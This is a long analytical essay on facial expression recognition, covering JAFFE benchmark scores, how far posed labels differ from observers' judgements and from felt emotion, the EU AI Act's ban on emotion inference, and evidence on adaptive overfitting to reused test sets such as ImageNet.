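Cha and Kwon's two results seem to contradict the explanation based on familiar faces, since their best score was higher for new women. They tested three networks, each with four combinations of measurements. In their tables, accuracy fell in five of the twelve cases when the women were new and rose in the other seven, although they write that performance fell for all methods. The accuracy of one network on its own rose from 67.3 to 75.6 per cent.

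Another measure in the same tables, the macro-averaged F1 score, did fall in all twelve cases. It combines precision and recall. For fear, precision is the share of pictures the program calls fear that have that label, and recall is the share of fear pictures that it calls fear. If these are $P$ and $R$, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\le\frac{P+R}{2},$$

and the macro average is the mean over all the expressions. Because the inequality holds for every expression, the average F1 can't exceed the midpoint of the average precision and the average recall. In Cha and Kwon's results for familiar women, it does so in ten of the twelve cases. One network has an average precision of 0.683, an average recall of 0.678 and an average F1 of 0.749, which is impossible under the definitions in the paper. The uniform fall in F1 is therefore poor evidence that new women were harder.

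The accuracies don't show that new women were easier, either. In the best case, accuracy rose from 75.8 per cent on familiar women to 81.0 per cent on new ones, but it varied between women with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the average has a standard error of about 5.4 points, more than the rise. The networks probably also had more pictures to learn from when they were tested on new women. In the test on familiar women, Cha and Kwon set aside a fifth of the pictures for testing and a fifth of the remainder for deciding when to stop training, which left about 117 for training. Leaving out one woman sets aside only about 18 pictures for testing.

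Their results on KDEF, a collection of posed expressions by 70 people, are more informative because a fall of a few points is much easier to detect with 70 people than with ten. Accuracy fell in all twelve cases when the methods were tested on new people, by between 0.2 and 10.9 points. The standard error for their full method with the simplest network is about 1.5 points.

The losses on KDEF are still much smaller than the 33 points in Sharma and Jurie's experiment. The size of the loss evidently depends on the method and the dataset, so nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount. On JAFFE, Cha and Kwon's networks reached only 67 to 76 per cent on familiar women, so they may have made little use of the women's identities.

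### The requested expression and the one people see

A larger test set with new women would give a better estimate of how often a program names the requested expression, but it would not show whether the program's answers match what people see in the photographs. Lyons checked how often the emotion that observers rated highest for a photograph was the one the volunteer had tried to pose. The two matched for every happy picture, 97 per cent of the sad and surprised ones, 90 per cent of the disgusted ones, 80 per cent of the angry ones and only 25 per cent of the fearful ones. The average was 81 per cent, or 93 per cent without fear.

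A program that always gave the observers' highest-rated emotion would therefore score only 81 per cent on the six emotions. That is lower than most published results, even though the program would match the observers' judgements perfectly. A program that scores 95 per cent must follow the pose label rather than the observers' top rating on at least 14 per cent of the pictures. Above 81 per cent, each point of accuracy lowers the greatest possible agreement with the observers by a point, so a program that scored 100 per cent would disagree with them on 19 per cent of the pictures.

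Happy and Routray's program gave the pose label for 30 of the 32 fear pictures, although observers thought most of those pictures looked more like some other emotion. It did worst on sadness, giving the pose label for 24 of 31 pictures, even though the observers' ratings almost always matched the pose. The women's attempts at fear probably share some features that a program can learn to connect with the label. Learning this connection is an achievement in pattern recognition, but it isn't the same as seeing fear in a face as a person would.

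This is also why comparing the 1998 network with the observers was misleading. The network scored 90.1 per cent and the observers' ratings agreed with the poses 81 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the network was better than people at recognising expressions. It had trained on labelled photographs of the same women, whereas the observers had seen no labels. Nobody had asked the observers to guess which expression the women were trying to pose, and the comparison turned their ratings into guesses afterwards. The network also had a seventh class, neutral, for which the observers had no word.

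A fairer comparison would give people the same preparation as the network, letting them study labelled pictures of each woman before naming the requested expression in new pictures of her. Or researchers could test the network on new women and score it and a separate group of observers against the average ratings.

Lyons has given two somewhat different accounts of this comparison. In 2020, Lyons wrote that Zhang was eager to claim in their joint paper that the network was more accurate than humans, and that Lyons had to veto the claim. In 2021, Lyons wrote, without mentioning a veto, that Zhang had compared the two rates and concluded that the network exceeded human performance. The accounts are compatible if the 2021 passage describes Zhang's own view. The published paper does compare the network with human observers, so Lyons can only have vetoed the conclusion that the network was better.

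JAFFE's README file warns about mixed emotions but still describes the pose label as the "predominant expression" in each picture. The ratings contradict that description for three-quarters of the fear photographs. The observers also saw some expression in every face that was meant to be neutral. Both results count against Videla and Mukamalla's claim that the set has "unambiguous ground truth".

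### Models trained on other faces

Testing on women the model has not seen in JAFFE still keeps the studio, lighting and instructions the same. Chen, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*, changed all of these at once. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on RAF-DB, a collection of more than 15,000 labelled faces from the internet, then tested it on other collections. It classified 107 of JAFFE's 213 pictures correctly, or 50.23 per cent. It scored 71.32 per cent on CK+, another set of posed expressions.

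Chen and colleagues also tested thirteen methods intended to improve such transfers, many of which adjust the model to the new pictures without using their labels. Scores on JAFFE ranged from 44.44 to 61.50 per cent. Their own method came first, and the runner-up scored 61.03, a difference of one photograph. Their method led the runner-up by about four points on average across five collections, so the case for it doesn't depend on JAFFE.

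The choice of training data can matter more than the method. One of these methods had a reported accuracy of 63.38 per cent on JAFFE when its inventors trained a network of their own design on CK+. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with ResNet-50 and trained it on RAF-DB, it scored 44.44 per cent. They used the same network and training data for every method so that such differences wouldn't distort the ranking.

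Some of the mistakes on JAFFE may come from the labels. People labelled the RAF-DB pictures by looking at them, so a model trained on them learns which expression viewers see, while JAFFE's labels record which expression the team asked for. According to Lyons's figures, the pose label differs from the observers' top rating for about 35 pictures, a sixth of the set. A model that perfectly predicted the observers' ratings would therefore score no more than about 84 per cent. Other things would have to explain most of the shortfall, such as the lighting, the black-and-white film and cultural differences in how people pose and judge expressions.

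These experiments took models trained on other collections and tested them on JAFFE, so they don't measure how well a program trained on JAFFE would do on other faces. There is little reason, though, to expect pictures of ten women in one studio to be better preparation than thousands of varied pictures. When Happy and Routray trained a program on JAFFE and CK+ together, its accuracy on JAFFE was 85.06 per cent, compared with 91.8 in the earlier test. This suggests that part of the higher score came from fitting the program to one collection. The two tests divided the pictures differently, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

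Cha and Kwon call their method generalizable because it improved results on five datasets, including two large collections from the internet. But they trained a new model for each dataset, so their results support only the claim that the same training procedure is useful for different kinds of pictures. Chen and colleagues' experiment is the better test of whether a model trained on one kind works on another.

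### What the score can support

A score of 95 per cent on a random division of JAFFE shows that the program can usually name the requested expression in another photograph of the same ten women, taken in the same conditions. That is enough to show that a new method works at all, while a score of 40 per cent would reveal a serious bug.

Large differences between methods within one paper can also be informative. In the 1998 classifier experiment, Gabor amplitudes scored 19 points higher than the positions of points on the face, a gap much too large to be due to two or three lucky photographs. This is good evidence that the amplitudes carried more information about these women's expressions. A two-point lead over a score copied from another paper is very weak evidence that a method is better.

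The best way to estimate a program's accuracy on an eleventh student photographed in the same studio is to test it on each woman in turn, using none of her pictures for training or tuning, and to report how accuracy varies between the women. Tests that leave out one woman at a time have given results from 55 to 81 per cent, although they differ in the number of expressions and in how strictly they kept the left-out woman's pictures out of the tuning. Even the highest of these figures would only measure how often the program names the expression the student was asked to make.

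## Is classifying posed expressions the same problem as recognising emotion?

Classifying posed expressions and recognising emotion are different problems, and a program can improve at the first without improving at the second. Lyons argued this at a conference in Tokyo in October 2007, nine years after co-writing the first paper to train a classifier on JAFFE. Lyons remarked that an uncritical reader might think expression classification was a solved problem because published accuracies were already so high.

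### Lyons's argument

Lyons (2007), in *Dimensional Affect and Expression in Natural and Mediated Interaction*, starts from the goal researchers usually gave for this work, which was to build a program or robot that could work out from someone's face how they felt and behave accordingly. A robot tutor, for example, might notice that a pupil was frustrated and offer an easier exercise. In practice, researchers replaced this goal with a smaller one, sorting pictures of faces into a few basic emotion categories. This was sensible because a standard set of pictures, with one correct answer for each, let them tune an algorithm and compare it with other people's.

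Classifying posed expressions leaves out context. People judge how somebody feels by combining the face with much else they know. The tutor would need to know whether the pupil had just made a mistake or was squinting at small print. A photograph of a face with a one-word label contains none of this information, so a program can keep improving on the benchmark without learning to use context. Lyons concluded that further small gains on standard datasets were unlikely to lead to practical use.

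Lyons pointed to the shortage of working systems as evidence. *HCI and the Face* (2007), a review by Lyons and the design researcher Christoph Bartneck, describes expression recognition as lagging behind other uses of the face in computing, such as eye tracking and face recognition. Lyons attributed this partly to "the curse of strong AI", meaning that many proposed applications tacitly assumed a machine with human-like social intelligence, which nobody could build.

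The shortage also has more ordinary explanations. Lyons had found that tilting the head changes the expression people see, while most programs of the time assumed a level, frontal view. Such a program could fail in an office even if reading emotions from faces were easy. The forecast about practical use has proved only partly right. Affectiva, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found customers in advertising and the car industry, although Lyons notes that in 2011 its software still confused some grimaces with smiles. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes Microsoft's claim that one of its services could detect what a person was feeling from video of the face. Sales of such software show that people wanted it, but they are poor evidence that it measures feelings.

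In 2021 Lyons insisted that the team had made the JAFFE pictures for a perception experiment, not to train machines. But in the 2007 paper, Lyons had described that experiment as the result of "a larger project to build a facial expression categorization system". The two statements are compatible, since the experiment itself used no classifier, but the 2007 description makes Crawford and Paglen's mistake about the set's purpose easier to understand.

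### From a feeling to a label

JAFFE's labels don't record feelings, so restoring the context would not be enough. A person's feeling, their facial expression, an onlooker's interpretation of it and the word stored beside the picture can all differ. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe the first three as a chain. Feelings and social conventions about what to show both affect how the face moves. An onlooker notices some of the movements and infers a feeling from them. Information can be lost at each step.

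In JAFFE, the label comes from the instruction given to the volunteer before the picture was taken. In collections of pictures from the web, it comes from an annotator, who looks at a face and names what it seems to show. Only the person in the picture can report what they felt, and even that report may be wrong.

| Source of the label | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| The instruction to the poser (JAFFE's pose labels) | The program can tell which expression the team requested |
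| Observers' judgements (JAFFE's semantic ratings, most web collections) | The program sees roughly what those observers see |
| The person's own report | The program can predict what people say they feel |

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that psychologists, too, have often presented results from posed pictures as measurements of how well people recognise emotions. They separate three questions: how feelings show on the face, how accurately onlookers infer feelings, and how onlookers respond to a face whatever the person feels. Posed pictures can help only with the last. In their original experiment, JAFFE's makers stayed within that limit by comparing a model only with what observers saw in the faces.

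Better labels are hard to get. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) point out in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that collections of genuine expressions are still rare, because strong emotions are difficult to provoke on request and trying to do so is ethically awkward.

### Do feelings produce the expected faces?

The missing feelings would matter less if each emotion had its own expression. If anger always produced a scowl and nothing else did, a scowl detector would also be an anger detector. Barrett and four colleagues, who come from different theoretical traditions, test that idea in their review. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, lists four requirements for the evidence. People must usually scowl when angry (reliability) and rarely scowl otherwise (specificity). Both findings must hold across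 different studies and populations, and researchers need independent evidence that the person is angry.

The best evidence on reliability comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13 per cent of the time, or 23 per cent when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that these emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

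A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It argues that the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and that it would have been larger still if the analysis had included studies of amusement and studies that follow the same person over time. The reply makes a good case on the psychologist's question of whether expressions are related to feelings. But a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation, so it is of little use to an engineer who wants to read a particular customer's mood.

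Specificity is harder to assess because, as Barrett and colleagues found, most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a woman scowls in 30 per cent of her angry moments and in only 3 per cent of her other moments, perhaps while concentrating, and that she is angry 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she is angry when she scowls is

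$$P(\text{anger}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{0.30\times0.05}{0.30\times0.05+0.03\times0.95}\approx0.34.$$

Scowls are ten times as common when she is angry as when she is not, yet about two in three have another cause. If she were angry a seventh of the time, as in a benchmark with seven equally common classes, the probability that a scowl meant anger would be 63 per cent. Balanced classes like JAFFE's can therefore make an expression look more informative than it would be in daily life.

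*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) measured both properties in 604 published photographs of actors. The photographer had given each actor a detailed situation, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of participants rated the emotions in the written situations, and three experts coded the facial movements in the photographs by hand. The actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the angry situations, and half of all the scowls were in situations with a different emotional meaning.

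To compare an actor's face with the textbook expression, Le Mau and colleagues used the score

$$m=\frac{2\times\text{number of movements in both}}{\text{total number of movements across the two}},$$

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The median was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise, which the team counts as moderate. Awe reached 0.63, but only two situations fell into that category. Most of the 13 emotions scored below 0.4.

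These are still acted expressions, and many of the situations would make a person feel several things at once, so a face that didn't match the main emotion may have matched another. Scherer and colleagues got results more favourable to the idea that expressions are predictable. They asked 20 professional actors to imagine events vividly and try to feel the emotion, and the actors used many of the facial movements that the team's theory predicted. The theory links movements to how a person assesses an event, for instance as sudden or beyond their control, so a movement can be predictable without belonging to a single emotion.

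Posed expressions are also more conventional than spontaneous ones. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, students in Canada and Gabon practised in front of a mirror and then posed each emotion so that their friends would easily understand it. Their faces matched the textbook expressions better than spontaneous faces do. The JAFFE volunteers did something very similar, watching their reflections as they took the photographs. Such pictures may be a better record of how people think fear looks than of how it actually looks.

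Neurological evidence is another reason to distinguish posed expressions from spontaneous ones. Dawel and colleagues cite patients who can smile on request but don't smile spontaneously at something pleasant, and others with the reverse problem. Voluntary and involuntary expressions evidently depend on partly separate pathways in the brain. They can also differ in timing, which a still photograph can't show.

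### What onlookers see

JAFFE shows how much judgements of the same face can vary between groups. The anger pose looked angry to 82 per cent of Japanese participants but only 34 per cent of Americans. Lyons also describes a disgust pose that 66 per cent of the Japanese and 18 per cent of the Americans saw as disgust. Lyons picked these two pictures to illustrate the effect, so the typical gap is probably smaller. But a classifier that labels the first picture "anger" agrees with most of the Japanese participants and only about a third of the Americans. Its score would be the same in both countries because the score depends only on the pose label.

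The differences can be larger among people who have had less contact with the conventions behind the pictures. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults in Tanzania and 45 adults in the United States and let them describe each in their own words. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73 per cent of the time and the Hadza 24 per cent. The Hadza also used fewer words for mental states of any kind, so some of the gap may come from a habit of describing facial movements instead of feelings.

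Many older experiments gave people a short list of emotion words to choose from, which produces much more agreement. Barrett and colleagues report that this method can produce apparent agreement even about invented emotions with made-up expressions. JAFFE's observers rated every picture on all six words, so they could record a mixture, but they could not say that a face showed something else.

Le Mau and colleagues also tested the effect of context, which was central to Lyons's argument. Some participants rated only the actors' faces, some only the written situations, and others the two together. Ratings of the face and situation together had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the situation alone, and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. Participants used the face but relied more on the situation. The experiment may exaggerate the situation's influence, because a written description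 can make an emotion more obvious than it would be to someone who walked in on the scene.

In JAFFE, the pose label can also differ from the emotion onlookers see. The emotion observers rated highest matched the label for only 81 per cent of the pictures.

### The case for reading faces

Many emotion researchers would dispute that faces reveal little about feelings. According to Ekman's theory of basic emotions, a small number of emotions evolved with their own facial signals, which people everywhere share, and local rules about when to show a feeling modify those signals. Barrett and colleagues report that 119 of the 149 emotion researchers who replied to a 2014 survey saw compelling evidence for characteristic signals of certain emotions. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, also defends the evolutionary account and co-wrote a public reply to Barrett on the subject.

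The theory can explain weak correlations between emotions and facial expressions. People hide anger from their employers and smile at dull parties, so the signal may exist even when nobody can see it. Barrett and colleagues think the variation is too great for that explanation. The dispute makes little difference to the designer of a classifier, because a program given only an employee's smile can't detect the anger behind it.

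Newer work on this side has moved away from six fixed expressions. In an article accompanying the 2019 review, Alan Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues argue that people express more than 20 emotions, using the voice and body as well as the face. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, they believe that models limited to six emotions and the face miss much of how people respond. Both sides therefore reject the view of emotion that JAFFE's labels would suggest if taken literally.

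*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or sports events, and about 70 per cent of this pattern was common to 12 world regions. This is strong evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary. But the network was trained on human raters' judgements of faces, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt.

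*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports what people in North America, Europe and Japan said they felt in response to 2,185 short videos, and how their faces reacted. The average expression that a video provoked predicted the average feeling very accurately, although individuals varied a lot and many expressions were subtler in Japan.

This result is compatible with the weak correlations in the meta-analyses. Suppose that each video provokes a feeling of the same strength in everyone, and that each person's expression follows it with a correlation of $r$, the rest being independent noise. If we average the expressions of $n$ people, the correlation becomes

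$$r_n=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}.$$

If 100 viewers all felt the same way, and each face reading correlated with that feeling at $r=0.30$ with independent errors, the average reading would correlate with it at about 0.95. Real viewers don't all feel the same, but the calculation shows how a hundred faces can be a good guide to a film's effect even when each is a poor guide to that person's feelings. An advertiser who tests a commercial on an audience may learn something useful from software that would be nearly worthless for judging a single job applicant.

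For some purposes, the feeling behind an expression doesn't matter. An animator wants to know whether viewers will see a character as sad, even though the character has no feelings. Dawel and colleagues compare expressions with judgements of trustworthiness, which predict behaviour poorly but still influence votes and criminal sentences. A researcher studying such effects needs to predict the impression, whether or not it is accurate. For these purposes, observers' ratings are the correct labels, provided the observers resemble the people whose impressions matter.

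### Larger collections

Since about 2017, many researchers have trained expression classifiers on faces from the internet. *Beyond Universality* (Singh, Dandapat and colleagues, 2026) lists two such collections, RAF-DB with 29,672 images and AffectNet with 1.5 million. The faces vary far more in age, camera angle and lighting than those of ten students in one studio, and some of the people weren't posing. These pictures are therefore a harder test of whether a program can cope with ordinary photographs.

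The labels are still onlookers' opinions. Georgiou and colleagues acknowledge this by defining facial expression recognition as identifying what a face displays. They call inferring a hidden state, such as felt emotion, pain or depression, facial affect recognition, and say it usually requires other information. Others are less careful. In *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception*, a survey of 6,157 papers, Kan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call facial expressions the most immediate manifestation of a person's emotion and psychological state. In *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe that the developers of several automatic tools have taken the connection between expression and emotion for granted, while psychologists still debate it.

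Singh and colleagues built their own dataset of 23,934 video clips of African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian people, in response to the shortage of African and South Asian faces in earlier sets. Video also preserves the timing of expressions, which photographs lose. Adjusting a network for differences in facial movement between the groups improved its results, so cultural variation affects these programs in practice.

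For the African and South Asian clips, four trained annotators chose one of seven expressions. Their agreement averaged 0.64 for the African clips and 0.70 for the South Asian ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then excluded clips on which the annotators disagreed, which made the remaining labels more consistent but also removed the ambiguous faces that a program would have to classify in use. Nobody checked the labels against what the people in the clips felt. Despite the paper's title, the dataset still uses the same seven categories for everyone.

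Recent models that take in both images and language could restore some of the context that Lyons missed. Georgiou and colleagues note that these models can describe an expression in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Given the whole scene, such a model might infer that a tearful athlete holding a trophy is happy. But if the annotators saw only the face and wrote "sad", that better answer would count as wrong. If they saw the whole scene, a high score would show that the model interprets scenes as the annotators do. That is useful, but the test would still leave out the athlete's own account.

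### Lyons's alternatives

Lyons ended the 2007 paper with three proposals. The first was to keep updating the benchmarks, beginning with the labels. A program would predict observers' average ratings of each picture on several emotion words, instead of assigning the picture to one category. Lyons expected collecting enough ratings to be a major obstacle.

JAFFE already had such ratings, and computer scientists eventually used them. In *Label Distribution Learning* (2016), Xin Geng converted each picture's six average ratings into proportions that add up to one, then trained algorithms to predict all six. This treats a face that looks partly surprised and partly afraid as a mixture of the two, which is what JAFFE's makers had intended.

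Converting JAFFE's ratings to proportions needs care because the scale starts at 1. One smiling picture has an average rating of 4.87 for happiness and between 1.13 and 1.32 for each of the other emotions. Dividing these by their sum makes the picture only 44 per cent happy, even though the observers saw almost nothing else in it. Subtracting 1 from every rating first raises the figure to 78 per cent. The graded labels are a clear improvement for studying perception, but they describe what a group of Japanese students saw in 1996, and they don't help a program recognise what the volunteers felt.

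Lyons's second proposal was to leave the interpretation to people. Computers would carry signals between them, for example by turning one person's pulse or other bodily measurements into a simple animation on a friend's screen. Lyons called these animations "Artificial Expressions", and the friends would work out over time what they meant. This avoids defining a correct label, and friends have context that a classifier lacks. But Lyons gives no measurements of how well people learn to read the animations, and the idea doesn't help when no other person is available, as with the robot tutor.

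The third proposal was to use the face as a deliberate control. Lyons and colleagues built a system in which small head movements steer a cursor and opening the mouth clicks the mouse. Other systems let the user shape the sound of a synthesiser or the stroke of a digital paintbrush. The reference list of *HCI and the Face* (Bartneck and Lyons, 2007) also includes one for entering text with the hand and mouth. Lyons describes the prototypes as robust and fast enough for live use.

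This proposal solves the labelling problem best. A user who opens her mouth to click means to click, so the requested action and the target are the same, and she notices at once if the system gets it wrong. A test with posed gestures would be fair for such a system if it included new users, ordinary surroundings, and talking and yawning, which the system must not mistake for clicks. But the proposal gives up the original goal of recognising emotion, which may be why it attracted less interest than software that was said to do so.

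### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons that closely resemble Barrett and colleagues' criteria: such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and don't generalise well across cultures and situations. It adds that they are intrusive and could lead to unfair treatment, particularly where an employer or school has power over the person being watched.

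The imbalance of power explains the narrower ban better than the scientific reasons do, because those reasons would apply equally to a shop that analyses its customers' faces, which Article 5 doesn't forbid. The exceptions have to be justified by a greater possible benefit or by the person having more to gain, since facial expressions are no more accurate a guide to emotion in therapy than elsewhere.

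The Act also separates expressions from emotions. Under its preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, does not count as emotion recognition unless somebody uses it to infer an emotion. An employer's program that reports a smile is therefore outside the definition, but the same program falls under the ban if the employer uses it to conclude that an employee is happy. The preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a system that only warns a pilot about fatigue is not covered.

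## Do scores hold up on freshly collected data?

When researchers collect new test data for an old image benchmark, the models' accuracy usually falls, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, but their ranking stays mostly the same. For image classifiers, most of the evidence points to causes other than repeated use of the old test sets. Many people had suspected repeated use because thousands of researchers had tuned their methods on the same pictures, so the best scores might have owed a lot to luck. Language models have a more direct problem, because their training data may contain the test questions.

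### How reusing a test set can inflate scores

Suppose a team tests 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 examples, and each has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. Chance moves a typical score by about 0.3 points. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will score about 91. If the team picks that classifier and reports its score, it overstates the classifier's accuracy by about a point, even though it ran every test correctly. Inflation from choosing methods by their results on the same test set is called adaptive overfitting.

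There is a limit to the damage if the team fixes all its models before seeing any scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one such model's score on $n$ examples differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

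$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

The guarantee no longer holds when a team uses earlier scores to design its next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that involves no learning. If there are 10,000 examples with two equally common labels, an attacker can submit 1,000 lists of random labels and record the scores, which will vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of half a point. Blum and Hardt's attacker then discards the lists that scored below 50. A slightly stronger version flips every label in those lists instead, which turns a score of 49.6 into 50.4.

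After the flipping, the 1,000 lists agree with the true labels 50.4 per cent of the time on average. The attacker combines them by majority vote. For a typical example, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are correct, give or take 16, so the majority is right about 60 per cent of the time. In general, the vote's score is roughly

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

On new examples, the same procedure would be right half the time, since it has no information about them. The scores of the 1,000 random lists are almost certainly within 2.3 points of their true accuracy, as the bound requires. The combined list's score falls outside that range because the attacker built the list from the others' scores. Without the flipping, the combined list would still score about 57 per cent.

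Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The attacker's public score improved rapidly, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50 per cent. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, rounded its scores to the nearest 0.001 of a percentage point at the time, but the attack works even when scores are rounded to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

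Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. An attacker who submits a random list therefore usually learns only that it was not a clear improvement. If the margin is $\eta$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant can see at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. This limits how many different sequences of models the feedback could lead to, so a bound for models fixed in advance can cover them all. The error in the best reported score then grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

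A leaderboard that hides small improvements might frustrate honest participants. To check, Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. The Ladder did no harm there, but the contest had little overfitting for it to prevent.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can still severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. A research field in which everyone reads everyone else's results somewhat resembles one participant with thousands of accounts.

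### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each and ran existing models on it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the originals. Two team members did the labelling that students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, the team took 10,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and hired online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

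Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model in the comparison dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. That drop is too large to be sampling error, since the margin for 10,000 pictures is about one point.

The models' ranking barely changed. AlexNet, whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning, ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet pictures. Among the ImageNet models the team singles out, the largest change was a rise from fourth place to first, and the top models were less than a point apart.

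If adaptive overfitting had caused the losses, later models should have lost more, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same pictures. They lost less. On CIFAR-10, a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.69\times\text{old accuracy}-72.7.$$

A one-point gain on the old pictures went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones. For ImageNet, the matching gain on new pictures was 1.1 points.

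A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with 98 per cent accuracy has made nearly all the easy gains and its remaining errors are on hard pictures. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that takes this into account. Each picture has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution, and each classifier has a skill $s$. If the average difficulty is $\mu$ and its variance is $\sigma^2$, accuracy is

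$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making all the pictures harder by the same amount subtracts a constant inside the brackets. For the best CIFAR-10 model, which fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, that constant is 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 for the weakest model, which had scored 85.6 per cent on the old pictures, predicts 73.0 per cent on the new ones. It actually scored 73.1. A uniform increase in difficulty thus accounts for the losses at both ends of the ranking, with no need for extra overfitting at the top.

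The fit is less exact on ImageNet. Based on AlexNet's drop in accuracy, the same calculation predicts 73.7 per cent for the best model, 1.5 points more than it scored. A little overfitting could explain the gap, but the new pictures may also have differed from the old ones in ways other than average difficulty. The experiment also can't detect overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

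### Why did ImageNet scores fall?

Recht and colleagues suspected that the way people had chosen the pictures affected accuracy. Workers saw candidates in a grid and ticked those that belonged to a named class, such as "throne". The share of workers who tick a picture is its selection frequency, and models are more accurate on pictures where it is high. For the main test set, the team matched the selection frequencies to those of the original pictures, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. When the team instead took the ten most often ticked pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Both new sets came from the same candidates, and the team had removed any pictures with wrong labels. Changing the selection method therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional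 networks that came after AlexNet.

Matching the frequencies did not make the old and new sets equally easy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the difference to noise in the measured frequencies, since only about ten workers had judged each picture. The paper illustrates the problem with two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one of fair coins. If we flip every coin ten times and keep the fair ones that came up heads each time, those coins have the same record as the first pile, but they are still fair. Similarly, a Flickr picture often had a high measured frequency by chance, since many of the candidates were poor examples of their class. An original ImageNet picture with the same measurement had already passed an earlier selection, so it was more likely to be a good example.

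Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original pictures and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, whereas earlier measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. When they repeated the matching with only five workers' judgements per picture, the gap in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise is the cause. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points. That remainder could come from overfitting or from some other difference between the pictures.

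Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, blame the scoring rule instead. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but ImageNet accepts only one of these as correct. They found that 48 per cent of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16 per cent of the originals. The 315 models they tested lost 6 to 14 points under the usual rule. When any valid label counted as correct, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point.

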